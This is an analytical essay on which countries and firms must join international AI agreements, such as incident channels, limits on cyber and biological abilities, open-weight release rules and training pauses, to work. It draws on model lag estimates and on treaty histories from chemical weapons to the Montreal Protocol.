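Limits on dangerous abilities are a weakest-link problem, because a criminal whom one company turns away can use another company's model if it is good enough. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attack code in the same tests. But it gained full control of its target in none of 41 tasks, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average. Someone who had to settle for Kimi K3 in July would have received noticeably worse help, so even limits that China hadn't joined would have delayed some attacks. A delay of a few months may be enough to repair software, though probably not to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

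The weakest-link problem is most severe for open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer can never withdraw a model once it has published the weights, and that other people can remove the safeguards. One company outside an agreement can therefore supply the whole world. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

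A rule on releasing open-weight models would need every country with a capable open-weight developer to join, above all China. The United States would also have to change its policy, because its voluntary review of new models doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Some people would oppose such a rule even if every country joined. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Critics reply that criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

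A longer pause in frontier training requires more countries to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could sustain a pause for about six months alone and perhaps a couple of years with China. A longer pause would need cooperation from the countries that make advanced chips and those that host large data centres.

| Agreement | Indispensable | Useful | Unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
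| Incident channel | US and Chinese governments, and developers who report to them | Other states with frontier developers | States with no systems to report on |
| Shared testing methods | At least one skilled institute | Other institutes, and developers of closed models | Any particular country |
| Limits on biological or cyber abilities | US, China and their frontier developers | Chip suppliers and data-centre hosts | States without capable developers or many chips |
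| Rules for open-weight release | Every state with a capable open-weight developer | Websites that distribute models | States without such a developer |
| Pause in frontier training | US and China, plus chip suppliers and hosts if it is long | Developers just behind the frontier | States with few advanced chips |

States in the last column may still have a fair claim to be heard.

### First illustration: a 24-month delay and one outsider

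Suppose the parties already have a system with some dangerous ability and agree to hold it back for 24 months. The best developer outside the agreement is 4 months behind and carries on as before. It reaches the same ability in month 4, so the world gains 4 months instead of 24.

Now suppose the outsider had been using the parties' chips and learning from their models, and that losing both cuts its speed in half. It then needs 8 months to cover the same distance, so the world gains 8 months. In general, the world gains *L/s* months, up to the full length of the agreement, where *L* is the outsider's lag in months and *s* is its new speed as a fraction of the old one. This outsider would have to slow to a sixth of its former speed for the world to gain all 24 months.

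The formula also shows why so many people start with the United States and China. If China joins and the next developer is 24 months behind, the world gains the full 24 months even if that developer doesn't slow down.

The illustration is too pessimistic about agreements that leave someone out because it omits enforcement and, less importantly, deterrence. Scher and colleagues would let the parties go beyond sanctions and disrupt an outsider's dangerous project if necessary. The deal might also deter the outsider. If the parties made clear that they would resume development as soon as the outsider came close, the outsider would gain less by hurrying and might prefer to join.

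It is too optimistic in another way, because it counts only the delay and ignores who has the ability afterwards. In the first version, the outsider would have the ability for 20 months while the parties still held theirs back. Amodei worries about this in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

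### How far behind the outsiders are

The 4 months in the illustration match Epoch AI's finding in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. This is not the gap between China and the United States, because OpenAI has published an open-weight model and Alibaba has kept some of its models closed. When Epoch AI compared the two countries, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

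In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. It warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, which it did not test. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released during most of 2025.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
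|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many kinds of task | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many kinds of task | 7 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
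| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, several kinds of task | About 8 months |

This table doesn't establish a trend. Epoch AI's October figure is newer than AISI's, but Epoch AI used different tests and a different model, so the gap in cyber abilities may not have widened.

The true lags may be longer than these figures. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies sometimes use their best models internally for months before releasing them. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests show. It added that private tests can exaggerate the gap, because the services that run open models for testers sometimes run them badly.

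The other number in the formula, the outsider's speed, is harder to measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can distill American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training material after its price has fallen. The article draws on estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about half of it.

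If that is right, a Chinese developer that could no longer learn from American models would need about 13 months instead of 6.5 to match a system that the Americans held back. Assuming half speed gives the same result, so it is a reasonable guess for China, but only a guess, because IFP had little evidence about distillation. Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it would benefit commercially from both measures.

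### Who has the computing power

According to the UN panel, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the world's largest AI supercomputers. IFP's ratio is about 16 to 1, but it compares the computing power that each country's leading laboratories can use, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both ratios are probably more useful than a count of countries or companies for judging who must join a pause.

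The difference is also large when individual data centres or companies are compared. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese companies can't easily close the gap by spending more, since the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

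ChinaTalk concludes from such figures that the United States could slow down without China and probably keep its lead. Each step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips loses relatively little ground. On IFP's numbers, a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling counts equally, American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose roughly three months of that lead.

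This is a good answer to the fear that China would overtake America if America slowed down. It doesn't show that an agreement without China would delay a dangerous ability for long, since a Chinese company could still develop it a few months after the Americans would have. Someone who cares mainly about American leadership can accept China's absence more easily than someone who wants time to make the technology safe.

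A bigger lead might not make Washington much more willing to slow down. When Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people there how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### Second illustration: six firms or twelve

A company can also be an outsider if it breaks the rules of an agreement its government has signed. Suppose each firm complies with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* firms comply is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.74 for six firms and 0.54 for twelve.

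China's many strong developers make this worse. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier firms and dozens of strong Chinese ones, with the leaders changing often. With 24 firms, the chance that all of them comply falls to about 0.29.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that firms decide independently whether to comply. If each government supervises its own firms so closely that they all comply or all cheat together, the twelve firms act like two, and the chance of full compliance rises to about 0.90. Firms can also influence each other for the worse, because one that catches a rival cheating may decide to cheat too.

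The illustration treats each firm's probability of complying as fixed, but in practice it depends on inspections, penalties and what the firm expects its rivals to do. If enforcement raised that probability to 0.99 for each firm, the probability that all twelve would comply would be about 0.89. Enforcement is harder between states. Barrett (1999) explains that cooperation fails when two countries face a prisoner's dilemma only once and have no authority above them. The threat of losing future cooperation, or access to chips, can make a promise more credible.

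The illustration also treats every breach as equal, although some do far more harm than others. The other parties lose little if a firm ignores an agreed testing method, but nobody can undo the damage if it publishes the weights of a model that can help build a biological weapon. A small firm that breaks a training limit may not have enough chips to do much harm, so inspectors should probably begin with the firms that have the most chips.

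### Verification changes who must join

How parties check on each other affects which countries an agreement needs. If inspectors count chips in person, every country that hosts a large data centre has to let them in. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating chips in fewer places, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

Chips could instead report their own location by measuring how long they take to get replies from servers around the world. Malaysia would then have to admit fewer inspectors, but chipmakers would have to build in the mechanism and protect it. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. With this method, the agreement would depend more on Taiwan and somewhat less on the host countries.

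Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe still need years of research, so an agreement signed soon would depend mainly on physical access, and therefore on the hosts. There would be many chips to count, as Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Checking a closed model would need its developer's help. One method is to run the test in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so neither side sees the other's secrets. A ban on publishing open weights would be much easier to check, because anyone can see when a company releases a model.

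### Exit clauses and the outsider who catches up

A government may accept more risk from outsiders if it knows it can leave. Finke looked at several arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly dealt with what happens when one country wants to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw if it explains which extraordinary events have made this necessary.

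Finke expects the most likely emergency for an agreement that caps training to be an outsider that was well behind acquiring enough chips to match the parties. The parties would need to withdraw before the outsider finished building its data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal. Only 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

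Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined and that every outsider has much less capacity. If China stayed out, the agreement would face an outsider that already had the data centres and was only months behind. A party that gave notice of withdrawal when it saw China gaining might still be bound by the limit when China caught up. So an exit clause can substitute for a weak state's membership, but it works much less well when the missing state is strong. A participation threshold, which delays a treaty until certain states have joined, could prevent the agreement from taking effect without China.

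If an agreement is so easy to leave that one outsider's new data centre is enough to end it, developers in member countries also have a reason to exaggerate that outsider's progress. The parties would need chip suppliers more to prevent such an exit than to run the agreement day to day, because an outsider that can't buy chips can't trigger the exit clause.

### How to tell whether two countries are enough

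An incident channel between two countries needs only those two, but a release rule also needs any third country that has a capable open-weight developer. It is uncertain whether two countries are enough for a long pause or a long-lasting limit on a dangerous ability. The most useful evidence on that would be how far behind the best developer outside the United States and China is.

Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years needs checking. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored about 135. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 134 in October 2024, which suggests Mistral was closer to seven months behind than two years. This evidence is old, and it is weak because the plausible range for Mistral's score ran from 125 to 136. Mistral could also learn from other companies' models, which a strict agreement might prevent. Epoch AI or the public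 testing institutes could regularly publish estimates of how far behind developers outside the two countries are, as they already do for China.

The next year may also show how much an outsider slows down when it loses help. Washington has restricted rented chips, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that China's lag may grow to as much as nine months. If the lag grew towards 13 months in 2027, that would support IFP's estimate and suggest that a third country would also slow down without American and Chinese help. If it stayed near seven months, either China found ways around the restrictions or its developers need less help than IFP thinks. Researchers would have to tell these explanations apart, because only the second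 would mean that outsiders can keep up on their own.

In a third, practical test, the United States and China could each hide some chips at a site and count how many the other's inspectors found. If the inspectors missed many, the two countries could hide chips from each other, and adding more members to the agreement would not solve that problem.

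## What happened when important participants were left out

Before they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, several governments held practice inspections at chemical plants to learn what a real inspection might miss and what a factory's owner would refuse to show. Negotiators later tried to design inspections for biological weapons, but American drug companies objected, the American government rejected the draft in 2001, and there are still no inspectors for biological weapons.

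The two cases differ in more than whether industry helped to write the treaty, so they don't show that industry's help makes a treaty work. The treaties that important states refused to join also differ in other ways. In each case, it is fairly easy to establish who was missing and why, but much harder to show that their absence caused what happened next.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

Some chemicals that can be made into weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. A ban on chemical weapons therefore needed inspectors inside private factories, which earlier arms control treaties had almost never required. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) describes the convention as the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated.

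Negotiators slowly learned about the factories. The Pugwash scientists began holding workshops on chemical disarmament in 1974. According to IDSA (2012), they visited plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States in the late 1970s and in other countries during the 1980s, and gave negotiators a place to discuss questions that were not yet ready for official talks. The chemical industry took an active part from 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, the Indian agency that carries out the treaty.

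Several countries then ran trials, according to records of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body where states negotiated the text. In February 1991, Britain and Germany reported on two joint practice "challenge" inspections, the kind that one country demands because it suspects another. New Zealand reported on its own trial the same month. A year later, Australia reported on another trial and a survey of its whole chemical industry.

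The finished treaty sorts chemicals into three lists and sets different duties for the plants that handle them. During a challenge inspection, the host can cover equipment or switch off screens that show secrets, but must then try to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

American chemical makers lobbied for ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out. The industry's main association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, as Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force* reported, and the United States joined four days before it took effect in April 1997. By mid-1999 inspectors had made more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, 120 of them at commercial plants.

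Consultation was only one reason for this success. The United States had proposed intrusive inspections in 1984, two years before the industry became active. The talks also gained urgency in 1984, when the UN announced that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. The end of the Cold War helped too. The companies gave the treaty's American supporters a useful ally in the Senate and probably made the inspections practical, but they didn't create the political will for a ban.

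Even workable inspections don't guarantee that countries will comply. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators from the treaty's inspectorate later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons.

### Why biology went differently

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant facilities and let inspectors visit some of them. According to the Acronym Institute, some fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, wanted to conclude the talks.

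The American drug industry was wary of letting visitors into its plants. A visitor who sees a plant's capacity can estimate how much of a drug the company expects to sell, and the layout of the equipment may reveal how the company keeps its costs down. The industry had also had a bad experience in 1994, when Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the State Department handled the visit badly.

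Some states would have let a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the voting members stopped it. American companies preferred a rule under which three-quarters had to approve it first. A little over a quarter of the voting members could therefore have ensured an inspection under the states' rule, but blocked one under the companies' rule.

Companies and scientists did find some common ground. In a joint paper on the site of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016), the drug makers' association and the Federation of American Scientists discussed a rule much like the chemical one. Under this rule, the host country could take any measures it thought necessary to protect secrets but had to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions by other means.

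On 25 July 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and said no changes could make it acceptable. The talks collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001) argued that the model used for chemical weapons doesn't suit biological ones. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and can be made economically only in a limited number of plants that an expert can recognise. If a country fails to declare such a plant, that is itself suspicious. But almost any biological facility of some size could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, and they kept opening, closing and moving.

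A hypothetical example shows why this troubled him. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them, and receives 50 visits a year. If one site is making weapons and inspectors are as likely to visit it as any other, their chance of reaching it is 0.5% in a given year and about 5% over ten years. In practice the chance would be lower, because a cheating government would not declare the site. The draft also allowed investigations of specific suspected sites, which this calculation leaves out and which would not depend on luck.

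Mahley had other objections. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country at the talks and did not want to expose it. The Pentagon and the CIA were doing secret biodefence research at the time. He also complained that some delegations wanted members to abolish their export controls, and that one had asked to remove every reference to companies' confidential information from the text.

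The same day, Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter, according to USINFO (2001). He would probably have denied it even if it were true, but the government had substantial reasons of its own. NTI points out that arms control treaties apply equally to all parties, so the United States could not inspect sites in Russia or Iran without allowing inspections of its own.

Historians of the talks disagree about whether the American refusal was decisive. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the negotiations would have deadlocked anyway because some states had wanted all along to weaken the convention. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, call the refusal a "huge mistake" based on illogical assessments. The support of some fifty countries is evidence against Ward's argument, although the Acronym Institute notes that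 some may have endorsed the text to gain easy political credit because they expected the United States to refuse.

The drug companies lobbied throughout, whereas AI developers are missing from the talks between Washington and Beijing. The companies' demands probably weakened the draft enough to make its critics in the government more confident. But the system they objected to might not have found much even with their help. Trials don't clearly distinguish the two cases either, since Britain and other countries had run practice inspections at biological sites as well.

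As a result, the ban on biological weapons still depends on trust and intelligence work. The US government believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes. The protocol might have made such programmes riskier to run. It might also have changed little, since the Soviet Union hid an enormous programme for years after joining the 1972 treaty.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty without China, France and India

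The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It allows only the states that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 to have them. These are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. The treaty took effect in 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it.

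France and China had the right to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear powers but stayed out until 1992. France valued its independence and said it would behave as if it had signed. China denounced the treaty as a device to protect the superpowers' nuclear monopoly. India refused to join because the treaty would have let China keep its bombs while forbidding India to build any. China had defeated India in a war in 1962.

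The three outsiders behaved differently. In 1976 France agreed to sell Pakistan a plant that could have extracted plutonium for weapons, but withdrew two years later under American pressure, long before it joined the treaty. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in the early 1980s. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and openly tested weapons in 1998.

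India's absence clearly mattered, because a treaty member with nuclear ambitions would have had to hide its programme from inspectors or withdraw. But India's quarrel with China caused both its refusal to sign and its decision to build a bomb, so signing alone would probably not have stopped it. Pakistan had begun its own programme in 1972, after losing a war to India and two years before the Indian test.

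China's behaviour also took time to change after it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In 1995, a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for the machines that enrich uranium. The next year, the Chinese government promised not to help nuclear facilities that were not under inspection.

The treaty still seems to have restrained many other countries. John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. In a 2016 study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members and found that joining made a country less likely to pursue a bomb. They tried to adjust for the greater likelihood that countries with no interest in a bomb would join. The historian Francis Gavin gives more of the credit to American alliances, threats and sanctions, which also worked on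 governments that might otherwise have left the treaty.

The treaty's members responded to the Indian nuclear test mainly by controlling supplies. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed conditions for selling nuclear equipment. France took part while it was still outside the treaty, so a government can sometimes help enforce a rule before it will accept the principle behind it.

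### Forty-four signatures

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. They are the countries that took part in the final stage of the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, Russia and China insisted on a clause that would include India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those three could still test.

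India regarded the list as coercion and had already said it would not sign. It blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, where every member has a veto. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The list was still in the treaty, however, and continued to delay its entry into force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect every small test.

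The list caused this deadlock, since more than 170 countries have ratified the treaty and a lower threshold would have brought it into force long ago. It is less clear how much harm the deadlock has done, because nuclear tests have become much rarer. Countries carried out more than 2,000 between 1945 and 1996. Since then, India and Pakistan have tested in 1998, and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017.

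The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit. Russia had stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the text existed. They also needed tests less than newcomers did, because they had decades of data and were learning to simulate explosions on computers. Still, governments that signed the treaty are legally bound not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect, and the text gave them an agreed standard for condemning anyone who tested.

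They also built most of the monitoring system before the treaty was in force. Its seismic and other stations recorded all six North Korean nuclear explosions. However, no government can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, so suspicions about a very small test can go unresolved. Countries can also abandon their restraint on testing more easily. In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary then said this would not involve nuclear explosions.

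### How the Montreal Protocol drew outsiders in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set out to protect the ozone layer by limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect only when at least eleven countries that together used two-thirds of the controlled substances had joined. Under this rule, countries that used little could not bring the treaty into force by themselves, and no single country except perhaps the United States used enough to block it.

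Members also had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders, and later products that contained them. The effect on an outsider depends on how many of its customers have joined. Suppose a country saves 3 units a year by continuing to use CFCs, but would lose 10 if all its trading partners refused its goods made with CFCs. If members buy a share *p* of those goods, staying out is worth 3 − 10*p*. The country gains by staying out if *p* is below 0.3 and loses if it is higher. Each country that joins therefore makes it more expensive for the next one to stay out.

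Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits were central to the protocol's success, and that the threshold reassured early members that they would not hurt themselves by acting alone. His argument fits the behaviour of countries that depended on exports, but it explains less about China and India, which had huge home markets and expected to need millions of refrigerators.

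China and India objected that rich countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer, and the ten extra years that the Montreal Protocol originally gave developing countries to comply did not satisfy them. In 1990 members agreed to a fund of $160 million over three years to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Money and technical help probably mattered more to them than the trade limits did, though members used both, so nobody can separate the effects exactly.

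It also helped that DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol. Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to its clearly defined scope.

Even after every country had joined the Montreal Protocol, governments still had to supervise companies. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a gas the treaty had banned, were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. China had been a party to the treaty for more than 25 years, but it took measurements of the air to reveal that some of its firms were ignoring the rules.

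### The Paris declaration

The AI agreements that the United States has refused to sign required much less of their signatories. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

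Britain did not sign the AI communique. A minister, Twycross (2025), wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a better answer to "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported a similar explanation from Downing Street, which denied that it was following Washington.

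The text gives this some support. A note at the top of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI. But the same note says that earlier summits took the same approach, and Britain had signed their declarations. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told the BBC he found it difficult to identify what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

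The Law Gazette thought that the United States and Britain had probably refused to sign the declaration for opposite reasons. Britain found the text too vague. The United States gave no formal reasons, according to the Gazette, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". DW reported that he also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, so China's signature may not have encouraged him to support the declaration.

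Damage from the refusal is hard to find. Britain signed separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability at the same summit. Companies kept publishing safety frameworks that year, according to Bengio and colleagues, although the home governments of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not signed. Uma Kalkar, who helps organise international meetings on AI safety, told Axios (2025) that Americans still attended them, though not always from the government.

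A year later, the United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. When it appeared, it had the support of 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). More countries seem to have joined over the next few days, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported support from 89 countries and the European Union, including every member of the G7 and therefore Britain.

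The governments that had refused to sign in Paris came back to a text with no concrete commitments. Its seven themes include skills, scientific discovery and economic growth, and Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The hosts may have learned from Paris to write something Washington would sign. If so, the refusal made the summits somewhat less ambitious but did not reduce their membership.

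But there were already other causes. France had widened the agenda from safety to jobs and culture before anyone refused to sign. An article in Lawfare describes a similar change in the G7, which now focuses less on safety and more on prosperity. The Trump administration was also reversing American policy at home, so any summit held after January 2025 would have faced the same pressure.

### The report Washington did not back

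The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues names an official of the US Department of Commerce on its advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists no American nominee. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's questions about why. The US government may have disliked the contents, or it may have been leaving international bodies in general, as it had withdrawn from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

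The scientific work doesn't seem to have suffered. The writers included people from eight American universities, and American developers still reviewed the draft. The US government lost its official channel for comments, and the report no longer had a US endorsement, though that endorsement had never committed Washington to anything.

The American refusal to accept the report could do political harm. If Chinese officials cite a finding in talks on AI, an American official who dislikes it can now reply that his government never accepted the report. No one has reported such an exchange. The refusal plainly didn't prevent the two countries from discussing risk, since their officials began an AI dialogue seven months after the report was published.

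### The remedies, and where to set the threshold

The cases show different kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| What went wrong | Case | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider carried on | India's nuclear weapons | Exporters restricted supplies | India built them anyway |
| Outsiders might have carried on | CFCs in China and India | Trade limits, money and extra time | Both joined within five years |
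| Required members blocked the treaty | Nuclear test ban | Voluntary restraint, and monitoring without waiting | Very few tests, but no on-site inspections |
| Inspections might not have suited the industry | Chemical weapons | Early consultation, trials and protection of secrets | Regular inspections at private plants |
| Inspections did not suit the technology | Biological weapons | Visits to a sample of sites, and protection of secrets | The United States refused |

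A participation threshold protects early members from restraining themselves while important rivals continue, but it gives a veto to anyone needed to reach it. A treaty that requires particular states to join can still succeed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named three states that had promoted it and wanted it to work, whereas the test ban treaty named a country that had already refused.

An AI treaty could follow the Montreal Protocol's example and take effect only once countries with a set share of the world's computing power have joined. On the UN panel's split of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. An 80% threshold could be met without China if every other country joined. A threshold above 85% and no higher than 90% would require both the United States and China to join, but no one else.

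That range is narrow, and it depends on how the negotiators count. If the American advantage over China were 16 to 1, as the Institute for Progress estimates for leading laboratories, and other countries still had 10%, the treaty could reach almost 95% without China. A threshold high enough to require China would then be too high for the two countries to meet by themselves. Naming the United States and China would be simpler, provided both had helped write the text and said they would ratify it.

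Governments could also build the monitoring system early, as supporters of the test ban did. The United States and China could start counting chips under a temporary arrangement while their legislatures debated the treaty.

### Private ownership, speed and copying

The nuclear treaties bound governments that owned the weapons. AI is closer to chemicals and CFCs, which private companies made, but those companies had less to lose from a treaty. Hardly any chemical firm in 1993 depended on poison gas for its income, and DuPont could sell other products in place of CFCs. A pause in frontier training would restrict the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic, which has no obvious substitute, so consulting them may not win their support.

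Inspecting AI would resemble chemical inspections in some ways and biological inspections in others. The largest training runs need large data centres, and an undeclared one would be about as suspicious as an undeclared plant for nerve gas ingredients. But the sixteen-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose could also cover many universities and ordinary businesses, and inspectors would then face something like the problem Mahley described.

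A nuclear test ban is easier to check than a limit on AI training because an underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries. A training run produces no such signal, though satellites can sometimes spot the building and its power supply. Governments that stop testing keep the warheads they have already tested, whereas a developer that stops training may soon have an outdated model.

The remedies that worked best in the other cases are less effective for software that anyone can copy. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can weigh what a country has and notice if some is missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, and a thief could copy it without removing the original, so nothing would be missing. The limits on trade in CFCs worked partly because customs officers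 could stop a refrigerator at the border, but they can't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model. Trade limits on chips are more promising, although they wouldn't cover chips already sold.

The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to overcome. Negotiators spent more than six years on the biological protocol before it failed. After signing, the chemical treaty took over four years to enter into force and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took twenty months. Even the Montreal Protocol, the quickest, took more than fifteen months, about twice the average lag that Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models. If an AI treaty took that long to enter into force, developers who were safely behind when governments signed it might by then have reached the ability it was meant to prevent.
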